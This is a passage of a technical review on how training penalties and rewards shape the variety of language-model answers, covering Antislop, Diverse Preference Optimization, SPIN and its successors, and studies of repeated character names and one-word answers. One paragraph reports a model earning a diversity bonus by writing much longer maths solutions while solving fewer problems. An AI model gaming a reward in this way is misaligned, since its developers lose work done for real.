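In the mathematics experiments, the penalized answers were wrong, whereas Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, penalize phrases for being overused. They had each model write 2,000 pieces from creative-writing prompts and divided the frequency of each word or short phrase by its frequency in human text. Gemma-3-12B used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do. Because the measure is a ratio, phrases that are common in both the model's writing and people's do not count as overused, so this penalty is much narrower than a penalty on every common answer would be.

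Their first tool, the Antislop Sampler, works while the model is writing and requires no training. It proceeds as follows:

1. After each new token, a program checks whether the text now contains a phrase from the list.
2. If so, the program goes back to the phrase's first token.
3. It multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), where s is a strength between 0 and 1.
4. It draws again from the tokens that are still reasonably likely.

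Suppose "tapestry" is on the list and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. With s = 0.2, the word's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.0099. The next candidate, "mural", has a probability of only 0.0005, which is too low to pass the filter in the last step, so the model still writes "tapestry". Waiting for the whole phrase also avoids blocking other words, whereas banning individual tokens to suppress "catatonic" could block every word whose first token is "cat". However, going back to rewrite cut output per second by 69 to 96 percent in tests with long lists.

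A second tool, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), trains the suppression into the model. Each training item is an unfinished text that stops just before a listed phrase, together with the token that would have begun the phrase and several alternatives. If a story has reached "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara" and the alternatives include "Nadia" and "Freya". The loss has three parts:

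- a preference term that pushes each alternative's logit above the rejected token's, and switches off once the lead reaches a set margin;
- a mild charge for moving the logits of these tokens far from their original values;
- a strong charge for moving any other logit.

This guards against the squeezing effect because the probabilities of several alternatives rise together, while those of the rest of the vocabulary stay roughly the same. But only tokens that passed the sampler's filter count as alternatives, so the method doesn't directly raise the probability of a very unlikely continuation.

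Paech and colleagues compared FTPO with DPO on the same preference pairs. The table shows writing quality, which a language model scored out of 100, and variety of wording relative to the untrained model.

| Gemma-3-12B | Reduction in listed phrases | Writing quality | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0% | 67.8 | 100.0 |
| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92.4% | 68.9 | 101.1 |
| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83.4% | 67.5 | 95.1 |
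| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82.0% | 63.0 | 91.0 |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81.4% | 54.6 | 73.9 |

The sampler removed every listed phrase and scored slightly higher on quality than the untrained model. Token banning with 8,000 phrases lowered quality to 28.

With the longer list, DPO reduced the model's variety of wording by a quarter and FTPO reduced it by a twentieth, so the damage depends heavily on how training applies the penalty. But FTPO didn't make the writing noticeably more varied. Either the lost phrases made up too little of the text to matter, or other typical phrases replaced them. The cutoff in the preference term was essential. Effectively disabling it raised suppression to 98 percent, but quality fell to under 20 and the model began repeating single words.

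None of these figures concerns viewpoints. A story can rename Princess Elara and keep the same plot and the same moral.

### Preferring rare answers to common ones

In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to whole answers. To make all good answers to a prompt about equally likely, they change which pairs DPO trains on. For each prompt, the model writes a pool of answers and a reward model scores them. Answers that score close to the best go into a good group, and those that score close to the worst go into a bad group. DPO then trains the model to prefer the rarest answer in the good group to the most common answer in the bad group. They judge rarity by the model's own probability for the answer, by how infrequent its words are in the pool, or by asking another language model.

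If a reward model scores a minority opinion too low, Diverse Preference Optimization usually won't penalize that opinion, because it first rejects the more common answers in the low-scoring group, but it won't promote the opinion either. Self-Contrast instead draws its rejected answers from those least like the reference.

One of their experiments comes close to a direct test of penalizing typical valid answers. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation, and more than a tenth of the people it invented were called Astrid. Any reply in the right format earned the same reward, so they drew both the preferred and the rejected answers from the valid replies, and rejected replies only for being common. They then sampled 10,000 replies from each model and, for each attribute, divided the number of distinct values by the number of valid replies.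 Averaged across the attributes, this ratio was 24 percent before training, 9 percent after ordinary DPO on fresh samples, and 54 percent after their method. The share of valid replies also rose, from 46 to nearly 100 percent, partly because they added pairs that favored valid replies over invalid ones.

The gain is probably larger than those percentages suggest, because the untrained model gave fewer valid replies and repeats accumulate as the number of replies grows. But every pair makes a rare reply more likely as well as making a common one less likely, so the experiment doesn't show what penalizing common replies would do alone.

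The results for fiction are more modest. When asked for five keywords for a story with a given title, the model trained with one setting of the method used 75 percent more distinct words than the DPO model, and its quality score was 6 percent lower. Lanchantin and colleagues then had the untrained Llama model write a paragraph from each list of keywords. These paragraphs had 15 percent more distinct words than those written from the DPO model's keywords, and only 6 percent more than those written from the untrained model's own keywords. Much of the variety in the keywords was lost in the stories, even by a measure that counts only words.

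### Rewarding difference only among good answers

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning for the same purpose. Its title refers to a test in which the trained model replied 100 times to "Name a shade of blue" and named 40 different shades. Before this training, the model, Qwen3-8B, named about 18.

During training, the model answers each prompt six times, under instructions that say only "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on. Each answer earns a reward for quality and another for its distance in meaning from the nearest of the other five, which the researchers calculate from text vectors, as in Self-Contrast. But an answer earns the second reward only if it passes a quality gate. The threshold is

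lowest score + α·(highest score − average score),

where the scores come from five answers by the original model to the same prompt and α is a constant.

The method trains with GRPO, which penalizes below-average answers, so it can penalize a good answer for being typical. Suppose six answers about car-free streets all pass the gate with equal scores. Five recommend expansion with exemptions, and each is 0.05 from its nearest neighbor. The sixth defends current access and is 0.25 from its nearest neighbor. The researchers weight distance by 100, so the first five answers each get a diversity reward of 5 and the sixth gets 25. The average is about 8.3, so training makes the first five answers less likely and the sixth more likely.

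On open-ended prompts that the model had not seen in training, the average distance between its answers rose from 0.132 to 0.482, compared with 0.274 for Diverse Preference Optimization. Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks also rose, from 62.9 to 73.2 percent. The size of the gain in variety is uncertain, because another table lists a distance of only 0.257 for the full method. Shorter training may explain the lower distance, since the comparison models in that table trained for half as long.

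Variety sometimes increased less, and quality sometimes fell. When the task was to propose a future scientific paper from earlier ones, the distance rose only from 0.155 to 0.176, and quality fell from 4.25 to 3.96. With the model's thinking mode on, the distance on a benchmark of open-ended questions tripled, but quality dropped from 4.90 to 3.39.

The method failed badly when it rewarded only difference, with no requirement for quality. The answers were almost unrelated to one another, with an average distance of 0.993, and accuracy under the role instructions fell to 10.7 percent. Hu and colleagues had a similar problem in mathematics. When they rewarded difference among all solutions, or only among wrong ones, the model earned the bonus by writing much longer solutions and solved fewer problems. Penalizing length stopped the growth, but accuracy stayed poor. Rewarding difference only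 among correct solutions worked, and the model solved half of the AIME 2025 problems within 32 attempts, 6.7 percentage points more than with an earlier method that tries to prevent entropy collapse.

Answers can differ in meaning without expressing different viewpoints. When asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of the best, the original Qwen3-8B named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The trained model named six different books, but four of them were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. The trained model seems to favor similar titles, and at least some of these books are doubtful answers to the question.

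Opinions also lack the simple check that makes the gate work in mathematics, where a program can confirm that an unusual solution reaches the right number. Whether an unusual opinion is good enough depends instead on a reward model's score. If the model scores every defense of current access below the threshold, those answers get no reward for being different, and training makes them less likely, along with other low-scoring answers.

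## The view that the target of training decides, not the penalty

In that last case, the reward model's scores determine whether the model keeps producing defenses of current access, and the penalty only puts those scores into effect. According to the third view, most training works this way. The model ends up giving answers that the demonstrations contain or that earn high reward, and penalizing its own answers mainly affects how it learns to do so.

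### Penalizing every answer equally

The view rests on a fact that the five-answer example has already illustrated: a penalty that falls equally on everything the model writes has no average effect. The update in GRPO, in the general form given in *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts* (2026), is proportional to the average of

A(y)·∇log p(y)

over answers y sampled from the model. The gradient ∇ is the direction in which to change the network's weights to increase a quantity fastest. A(y) is the answer's advantage, which is positive if training should make the answer more likely and negative if less. If every answer gets an advantage of −1, the average update is minus

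Σ p(y)·∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over all possible answers. The first step works because ∇log p(y) equals ∇p(y)/p(y), and the last because the probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are. Nothing here requires each answer to have its own logit, so the result also holds for real models, whose answers share tokens and weights.

The result is exact only for small steps. In the five-answer example with η = 1, A's probability falls from 0.600 to an average of 0.579 across the five possible steps, and E's falls from 0.0100 to an average of 0.0096. Individual steps still move the model at random, and a uniform penalty does not pull it back.

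A penalty on samples freshly drawn from the model pushes it in a particular direction on average only if the penalty is heavier on some samples than others. Otherwise, the direction has to come from something else in the training, such as examples of good answers.

The result also fails if the penalized samples come from an earlier version of the model. If that version gave answer v the probability q_v, the penalty changes v's logit by η·(p_v − q_v) on average. This lowers the logits of answers that have become less likely since then and raises the logits of those that have become more likely, so the penalty amplifies whatever change the rest of the training has begun.

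### Self-play fine-tuning and its target

Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, is a good test of this reasoning because it penalizes the model's own answers regardless of their quality. Chen and colleagues start with a supervised fine-tuned model and take 50,000 of its training prompts, each with one reference answer. In each round, the current model, p_t, answers every prompt, and they train a new copy to favor the reference answers over the model's answers. The new copy then generates the rejected answers for the next round. The loss is the DPO loss, with the previous round's model as the reference and λ in place of β.

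At the start of a round, the new copy is identical to the model that wrote the rejected answers, so the penalties cancel on average. The average change in the logit of answer v is then proportional to

p_data(v) − p_t(v),

where p_data(v) is the frequency of v in the demonstrations. Supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations would begin in exactly the same direction. After the first step the rejected answers are slightly out of date, and the penalty begins to amplify the movement that the demonstrations started.

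Chen and colleagues prove that the process stops only when the model's distribution matches that of the demonstrations, provided the network can represent that distribution. For a model that already matches, staying put minimizes the loss whatever λ is. For any other model, some value of λ makes a further change worthwhile. They also derive the exact result of one round, if training finds the lowest possible loss:

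p_new(y) is proportional to p_t(y)·( p_data(y) / p_t(y) )^(1/λ).

Suppose a model uses a dialect form in 4 percent of its answers, and the form appears in 0, 4 or 10 percent of the demonstrations. In the table, dialect and standard answers are the only two options.

| Dialect in demonstrations | Average first push on the dialect form | Share after one round, λ = 1 | Share after ten rounds, λ = 5 |
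|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.04 | 0% | 0% |
| 4% | 0 | 4% | 4% |
| 10% | +0.06 | 10% | 9.1% |

In all three cases SPIN rejects every dialect answer the model writes. In the first case the dialect disappears, but supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, which has the same target and no penalty, would also eliminate it. In the second the dialect does not decline, because the demonstrations offset the penalty. In the third it becomes more common.

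The choice of λ matters more than the theorem implies. Each exact round multiplies the remaining error in the dialect's log-odds by 1 − 1/λ, so the rounds converge only if λ is greater than one half. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 until the last round, when they raised it to 5. At 0.1, an exact round would raise the dialect's share from 4 percent to 99.9 percent, far above the 10 percent target, and the next round would reduce it to almost zero. These swings did not happen, presumably because real training takes small steps and makes only two passes through the data in each round.

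Chen and colleagues call their demonstrations human data, but the demonstrations come from UltraChat, whose makers generated its dialogues with OpenAI's models. The target was therefore another language model's style. When a prompt asked how commuters in Southampton travel, the original model gave precise percentages, probably invented. The reference answer begins with a disclaimer that it lacks access to current data, and after one round of training the model's answer did too. Each prompt has only one reference answer, so a model that matched the data perfectly would give that answer every time. A model can learn to vary its answers to a single question only by generalizing from the variety across questions.

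### Why later researchers changed SPIN

Two papers led by Yibo Wang identify problems with SPIN. In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B for five rounds and averaged its scores on ten benchmarks. With SPIN, the average rose from 48.4 to a peak of 49.3 after three rounds, then fell to 48.6. They attribute this to the loss depending only on the gap between the model's answer and the reference answer. If the two are identical, the gap is zero whatever the model's weights are, so the pair provides no guidance.

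This explanation applies best to questions with one expected answer. If the demonstrations and the model both give several answers in the same proportions, most random pairs still contain two different answers. The loss is then lowest only when the model's distribution matches that of the demonstrations. SPIN's target is therefore better defined for questions of opinion than the extreme case implies, as long as the demonstrations contain more than one opinion.

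SPACE replaces the comparison with two classification tasks. The model learns to recognize reference answers as real and its own as generated, and the loss has a separate term for each. Training raises the probability of answers that are more common in the demonstrations than in the previous model's output, and lowers the probability of those that are rarer. The target is still the demonstrations' distribution, and the exact solution reaches it in one round. The average benchmark score rose in every round, reaching 52.4.

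*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes T-SPIN, which adds a third answer, written by the model as it was before the first round. T-SPIN trains the model to favor the reference answer over the current model's answer, and the current model's answer over the original one. The second comparison still guides training when the first has weakened. T-SPIN also stops using the previous round's model as a reference and introduces an entropy term in its derivation, so the loss depends directly on the answers' probabilities.

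That last change affects the target. With only the first comparison, an exact round leaves the model unchanged when its probabilities are proportional to p_data(y)^(1/(1+α)), where α is the weight of the entropy term. This distribution is flatter than that of the demonstrations. If there were only two answers and α were 1, an answer used in 10 percent of the demonstrations would settle at 25 percent. The second comparison shifts these probabilities again, depending on what the original model wrote.

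*IRIS* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places SPIN, SPACE and T-SPIN in one family of methods that differ in how they measure the distance between the model and the demonstrations. The researchers tested these methods on tasks such as mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. Those scores don't measure how varied the answers to one prompt were, or whether a rare form of speech or a minority opinion became more or less common.

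### Variety after fine-tuning on survey answers

Plain supervised fine-tuning provides better evidence that demonstrations control variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures concentration by the chance that two answers to the same prompt match, called S in the five-answer example. The paper divides the model's S by the S for people. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means its answers are more varied than theirs.

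Researchers fine-tuned four small Gemma and Qwen models on answers to three large surveys of social and political attitudes: the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Before training, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough examples, all four came close to 1 on every survey. In a second experiment, on people's solutions to programming problems, the models started with ratios between 0.74 and 1.64. Training moved these toward 1 from both above and below, so demonstrations can reduce variety as well as increase it.

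Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the model's chance of a match can differ from the people's by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If that divergence is 0.01, the difference can't exceed 0.1.

The survey experiment is unusual in training and testing on people's opinions, but a ratio of 1 doesn't mean the model expresses the right ones. Swapping the probabilities of A and E would leave S at 0.43 while making the rarest answer the most common. A median can also hide questions on which a small minority's answer disappeared. The experiment shows that a target can control variety, but not that it would still do so with a penalty added, because the training contained none. Skobelev and colleagues cite other work in which some model families lost most of their variety during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO, so a penalty can't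 be the only cause of narrowing.

### What a small difference in reward does

When training uses a reward instead of demonstrations, its target is the exact solution given earlier, which makes each answer's probability proportional to p_ref(y)·exp( r(y) / β ). Lambert calls this the "reward-tilted reference" in a lecture on reinforcement learning from human feedback. The target stays close to the reference model when β is large and concentrates probability on the highest-reward answers as β shrinks.

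Subtracting the same number from every reward leaves this target unchanged, because the extra factor cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Only differences between rewards affect the target. A reward of 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones therefore has the same target as 0 for good answers and −1 for bad ones, even though the second version uses only penalties.

Those differences count for a great deal. If one answer earns Δ more than another, the target multiplies its odds against the other by

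exp( Δ / β ).

With Δ = 0.1 and β = 0.02, the factor is about 148. The table shows its effect on E, which starts at 1 percent, when E's reward is 0.1 above or below the reward that A to D all receive.

| β | Factor for a reward gap of 0.1 | E's share if it scores higher | E's share if it scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.37% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 60% | 0.007% |
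| 0.001 | about 10^43 | almost 100% | effectively 0% |

The same training could make the rarest answer the most common or nearly eliminate it, depending on a difference in reward that may be smaller than the reward model's error.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that loss of diversity is often the correct solution to the problem developers set. They show that under common settings the target itself is concentrated, so more computing power or a better training algorithm would not help. They identify two causes. When β is small, such as the commonly used 0.001, slight differences in reward produce enormous differences in probability. When answers earn equal rewards, the target keeps their proportions from the reference model, so a valid answer that was rare stays rare relative to the others.

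Equal rewards, though, preserve an existing imbalance rather than create one. That reassures anyone worried about losing opinions the model used to express, and disappoints only those who want training to correct the imbalance. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate how much extra reward a correction would take and use the result to design a training method. With β = 0.02, E would need about 0.08 more reward than A to become equally likely.

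Other researchers are more optimistic about the KL penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that it prevents collapse, in the sense that any answer with a nonzero probability under the reference model keeps a nonzero probability. This is consistent with GX-Chen and colleagues, because a probability of 10^−45 is above zero even though no user would ever see the answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward a single outcome to the goal of maximizing average reward. The KL penalty only opposes that pressure, so developers have to tune it carefully.

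### Rewards that favor the majority and the familiar

A reward learned from people's comparisons can contain gaps unrelated to quality. Suppose the annotators accurately represent the public and choose the answer that matches their own position, without judging the other to be bad. Suppose also that 80 percent prefer an answer that recommends expanding car-free streets to one that defends current access. DPO models this share as σ(Δ), where Δ is the reward gap, so the gap is log 4, or about 1.39. The training target then multiplies the reference model's odds of the majority answer by 4^(1/β). If the reference model gives the two answers equally often, the target reproduces the 80–20 split when β is 1, but makes expansion about a million times as likely as current access when β is 0.1.

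Annotators may also prefer familiar text. According to Skobelev and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that annotators tend to favor responses that are more probable under a base model, meaning one that has not yet gone through post-training, even when the responses are equally correct. This preference is called typicality bias. Collecting more comparisons would not remove it, because a reward model that learned the annotators' preferences perfectly would learn the bias too.

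Suppose that A to E are equally good, but annotators' scores include a bonus of c·log p_ref(y), which is larger for more likely answers. The target is then proportional to p_ref(y)^(1 + c/β). If c equals β, the original probabilities are squared and then rescaled to sum to 1. A rises from 0.60 to 0.83, E falls from 0.01 to 0.0002, and A becomes 3,600 times as likely as E. If β is small, even a slight bias can have a large effect. An algorithm that only rewarded answers would have the same target, so replacing penalties with rewards would not stop E from becoming rarer.

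### Which part of the loss leads to the final answers

The third view implies that in a loss with two parts, the part that raises good answers should determine which answers the model ends up giving. Wang and colleagues tested something close to this in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* by measuring whether each part of the loss moved partly trained models toward the finished model's answers. They call this method endpoint probing, and the endpoints are the finished model's answers to new prompts when it always chooses the most likely token. The score for each part of the loss is the dot product of its update and the gradient that would make the endpoints more likely. A positive score means that a small step on that part would move the model toward its eventual answers.

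The scores closely tracked how the endpoints' likelihood changed after actual single steps. The table shows where each part of the loss pushed the model.

| Training | Part that raises answers | Part that lowers answers |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty only, to make a model forget facts | absent | toward the endpoints |
| DPO, prompts like those in training | toward | no clear effect |
| DPO, prompts from another dataset, early | toward | away |
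| DPO, prompts from another dataset, late | away | toward |
| PPO and GRPO | toward | away |

The results for DPO on familiar prompts fit the third view well, since the preferred answers guided the model to its final answers, and the results for PPO and GRPO fit it too. But late in DPO training, the penalty, not the preferred answers, moved the model toward its final answers on prompts from another dataset. This exception could matter for the opinions people receive, because they will mostly ask a deployed model questions that were not in its training data. In the forgetting experiment, a penalty brought the model to a stable end point without any positive examples. That is compatible with the zero-average result, because the penalty applied to a chosen set of answers and not to everything the model wrote.

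Penalizing some answers does not necessarily harm a model. When Wang and colleagues removed the penalty on rejected answers early in DPO training, or the preferred answers late in training, the models won fewer comparisons. Gradually shifting weight from the preferred answers to the penalty gave better results than ordinary DPO.

The endpoints are the answers a model gives when it always picks its most likely token, so the method traces how training builds the modal answer. It gives no information about the less common answers the finished model would produce under ordinary sampling. Pushing away from the endpoints could protect minority opinions, but it could just as well make nonsense more likely.

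### Whether training reaches its target

Supporters of the first view can accept the mathematics about targets and still object that real training doesn't follow it. Their best example is SPIN, whose reference answers should, in theory, become as likely as they are in the data. In their SPACE experiments, Wang, Chen and colleagues found that SPIN made the reference answers less likely than they had been at the start of the round. The gap between these answers and the model's own widened only because the likelihood of the model's own answers fell faster. Wang, Sun and colleagues found that the reference answers even became less likely than the generated ones. This resembles the likelihood displacement that Mouiche and Bahi measured in DPO. A dialect form that appears in 10 percent of the demonstrations should rise from 4 percent, but it may not if training makes the demonstrations themselves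 less likely.

Reinforcement learning raises a similar doubt. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that GRPO reinforces the first high-reward solution it finds and then stops exploring alternatives. They attribute this to reverse KL, the form of KL divergence that such training minimizes, which they say favors a single peak. GX-Chen and colleagues dispute that explanation. In their simulations, a sufficiently flexible model trained with reverse KL covered several peaks whenever the target had several. But they are describing a model that has fully reached its target, and a language model that stops sampling an answer early in training may never reach it. Without the KL term, the target also doesn't determine the proportions among equally rewarded answers.

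A comparison by Chen and colleagues also suggests that the target alone doesn't decide the outcome. SPIN, which includes the penalty, has the same target as supervised fine-tuning when both use the same demonstrations. Another pass of supervised fine-tuning over the full dataset lowered the model's average on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 57.2, while four rounds of SPIN on a quarter of the data raised it to 63.2. To test whether the same is true of viewpoints, researchers could repeat the experiment with demonstrations that contain known shares of dialect or of several opinions, and count those shares after training.

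## What replaces a suppressed answer

The three views disagree first about what happens when a developer or a user blocks a model's usual answer. The other answers might all become more common, or the second most common might take over. If the replacement becomes overused in turn, that is called displacement. In the five-answer example, penalizing A had some of both effects. Counting opinions before and after training would also help settle this disagreement. Two studies from 2026 provide evidence from real models, one on the names of fictional characters and the other on one-word answers to simple questions.

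### Banning a model's favorite names

Language models reuse a few names and other words in fiction. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models and found that 88.3 percent contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara", "Elara" and "lighthouse". Elias appeared about 900 times as often as in recent novels. Only 3.8 percent of the stories in Olmo 3's post-training data contained any of the 11 words, so the models were not just copying the most common stories in their training data.

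Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, compared eight strategies for naming characters, including leaving the model alone. They used 20 models to write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. For each model and strategy, they calculated the probability that two randomly chosen characters have the same name:

Σ c(c − 1) / ( N(N − 1) ),

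where c is the number of characters with a given name, N is the number of named characters, and the sum runs over all names. This collision probability is S from the five-answer example, adjusted for drawing two different characters. If 10 of 100 characters are called Elara and the other 90 names are all different, it is 0.9 percent.

The sum has two parts, one for known names and one for emergent names. Known names made up at least 2 percent of the model's characters before any intervention, and all other names are emergent. A strategy that removes repetition lowers both parts, while one that shifts it to other names lowers the known part and raises the emergent part.

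The table compares four of the strategies. A name counts as real if it appears in an official list of names for the story's language.

| Strategy | Share of the most common name | Collisions from emergent names | Distinct names | Real names, English | Real names, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 20.9% | 0.2% | 75 | 52% | 43% |
| Instruction to avoid clichéd names | 22.8% | 0.5% | 78 | 46% | 42% |
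| Ban on the model's 20 most common names | 7.9% | 1.4% | 154 | 20% | 9% |
| Running counter, strict version | 2.6% | 0.4% | 206 | 44% | 42% |

The general instruction did not reduce collisions. They became more frequent in 13 of the 20 models, though the average increase of 1.1 percentage points could be due to chance.

The ban list worked better, but models began repeating other names. Gemma 3 27B had used Tiber 68 times and replaced it with Hemlock, which it used 44 times. Ministral 3 14B had used Elias 30 times and now used Veyra 42 times. Models also sometimes ignored the list, which was only an instruction in the prompt. Qwen 3.5 9B used Barnaby, its third most common name before the ban, 10 times before the ban and 25 times after it.

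Ban lists removed most of the concentration in Mozo Quesada and colleagues' data, although they conclude that the lists "merely displace concentration". Collisions from known names fell from 7.0 to 0.2 percent, while those from emergent names rose by 1.2 percentage points, so less than a fifth of the lost concentration came back under new names. The number of distinct names also doubled, but the added names were largely invented. The share of real names fell by more than half in English, Spanish and German, and by almost half in French. If opinions behaved the same way, blocking the common positions would produce a more varied set that included many positions nobody holds. That is why Wu and Bodhwani want coverage measured together with validity.

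The ban backfired in one model, Llama 3.3 70B. It rarely names its characters, but when given a list of forbidden names, it began naming characters and called 78 of them Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine. Its collision probability rose from 2.8 to 8.1 percent.

All these strategies work through prompts and selection, so they don't show what a penalty in training would do. The study includes only one model retrained to avoid overused phrases, a Gemma 3 27B that used Paech and colleagues' method. Its collision probability was 4.4 percent, compared with 9.1 percent for the ordinary version, but here too some new names became more common.

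### Why a moving penalty works better

The running counter is part of a procedure that Mozo Quesada and colleagues call speculative naming:

1. The model writes a story with placeholders instead of names.
2. In a second call, it uses verbalized sampling to propose five sets of names, each with a stated probability.
3. A program scores each name by its share of the characters in the model's original stories or in the current run, whichever is larger. The count for the current run takes effect after 50 names.
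4. In the strict version, the program chooses the set with the highest stated probability in which every name scores below 2 percent. If there is no such set, it takes the one with the lowest total score.
5. The program inserts the names and updates its count.

With this procedure, the average collision probability fell from 7.3 to 0.4 percent. Most of the improvement came from the first two steps, which lowered the probability to 0.8 percent without any penalty. This suggests that the models had plenty of other names available and only needed to be asked for several at once. The 0.4 percent figure also understates the repetition, because it treats Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne as different names. Counting first names only, the probability is 1.0 percent, barely better than the 1.1 percent from a strategy in which a second model reviews each story and sends back overused names.

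The counter's own effect is clearest over a long run. Without it, Elara remained the most common name throughout 209 stories by Qwen 3.5 9B, at 9 to 12 percent of characters. Adding the counter soon made Elara less common, and Kaelen became the most common name, at only 4 to 6 percent. In all 19 models that regularly name their characters, the name that was most common without the counter ended with a smaller share under the counter's strict version.

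A fixed list doesn't penalize the answer that replaces a suppressed one, however common the replacement becomes. A counter penalizes each answer according to how often it has appeared, so the penalty grows for the new favorite and shrinks for the old one. The milder version of speculative naming multiplies a candidate's weight by exp(−10·s), where s is its score. In the five-answer example, the last column gives the shares at which this process settles, assuming that A to E are always the candidates and s counts only the current run.

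| | Start | Delete A and rescale | Running counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| E | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.07 |
| Chance that two answers match | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.24 |

Deleting A makes repetition slightly more likely, because B dominates the remaining answers. The real ban lists did not have this effect on average, probably because they removed 20 names at once and there are far more than five possible names. With the counter, A is still the most common answer, but E becomes seven times as common.

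A moving penalty in training can't be expected to have the same effect. In the earlier example, three training steps, each penalizing the most likely answer at that point, hardly raised E, because every step favors answers that are already likely. The counter instead reduces the weight of common answers and leaves rare ones alone.

The counter also pushes answers toward equal shares, regardless of their merit. This helps with coverage, but if one person in a hundred holds opinion E, giving it 7 percent of the answers makes the model less representative of the population.

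### The shared second choice

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) compared models that give the usual answer with those that give another, without suppressing any answers. It put 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", to 105 models, eight times each. Oak made up 95 percent of the answers about trees, and in 28 of the 96 categories a single answer accounted for at least 80 percent of responses.

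Parikh scores each answer by its surprisal, which measures how unusual it is among the answers of all the other models:

−log₂( (n + 1) / (T + V) ).

Here n is the number of times the other models gave that answer, T is the total number of answers they gave, and V is the number of distinct answers in the category. An answer that makes up half of the others' answers scores about 1 bit, and one that makes up an eighth scores about 3 bits. The models' average scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional model, to 5.30 for Phi-4.

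When models did not give the most common answer, they mostly gave the same second one. Mustard made up 91 percent of the condiments other than ketchup, Tesla 95 percent of the inventors other than Edison, and mango 77 percent of the fruits other than apple. In each of these categories, one answer has at least a 75 percent share, so the figures may not apply where answers are more evenly spread. In the five-answer example, B makes up only 62.5 percent of the answers other than A.

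Models differed in how far down the list of common answers they went. Excluding the most common answers, 82 percent of the distinct answers Claude Opus 4.5 gave ranked second or third across all models, compared with 18 percent for Phi-4. The same penalty could therefore affect these two models quite differently.

An earlier version of the census, with 44 models, included a request for "an unusual fruit". This tripled the number of distinct fruits, from 4 to 12, but durian became the new favorite with 44 percent of the answers, and rambutan accounted for another 34 percent.

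Models' second choices often differ from people's. Parikh compared models' answers in 20 categories with published records of the first example people gave. On average, the most common answer made up 69 percent of models' answers and 36 percent of people's. For fruit, 14 percent of people said "orange", but only 3 of 828 model answers did. Apple made up 83 percent of the model answers. Deleting it and rescaling the rest would raise orange to only about 2 percent, and most of the freed probability would go to mango.

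The comparison between people and models is rough. The human data came from American undergraduates around 2004, who listed several examples, while the models gave one answer at a time. A wider sample of people would probably vary more. The census also can't show that a model trained not to say "apple" would say "mango". A model that already answers differently may have had different training data, and a penalty on "apple" could also lower the probability of related fruits.

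### Which answers can take over

To find out when the shared answers appear, Parikh tested open models whose developers had released a checkpoint after each stage of training. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the share of answers matching the most common answer across the 105 models was 23 percent in the base model, 54 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 58 percent after preference optimization, and 57 percent after reinforcement learning. The largest change therefore came during supervised fine-tuning, which has no explicit penalty. Part of that change is the model learning to answer questions, because base models continue text and don't reliably reply.

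A more direct test compared the probabilities that base models gave to about six of the most common answers in each category. The base models already gave the shared answer the highest probability in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent expected by chance. Supervised fine-tuning did not raise that proportion.

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested how easily training can change a model's most common answer. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand examples, including one metaphor for each of five topics, and then sampled 100 metaphors per topic. When the training example used an image the model already favored, such as time as a river, that image appeared in 48 to 92 percent of the new metaphors. When the example used the model's sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1 to 12 percent. An example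 comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model still wrote about rivers 48 percent of the time. The model adopted an implausible image only after the researchers repeated its example five to seven times.

This experiment made chosen answers more likely and penalized none, but it suggests that when an answer is suppressed, the model will most likely replace it with one it already favors. It also suggests a remedy, since a few repeated examples were enough to establish an answer the model would otherwise almost never have given.

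Training after supervised fine-tuning seems to keep a model choosing from the same few answers. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) gave OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 random-choice tasks such as picking a digit. The base models' choices varied with the wording of the request, but after supervised fine-tuning each model's distribution was nearly the same for every wording. Preference optimization and reinforcement learning then shifted probability among the options that were already common, and on most tasks gave those options an even larger share. Both stages reward some answers and penalize others, so the study can't isolate the effect of the penalty.

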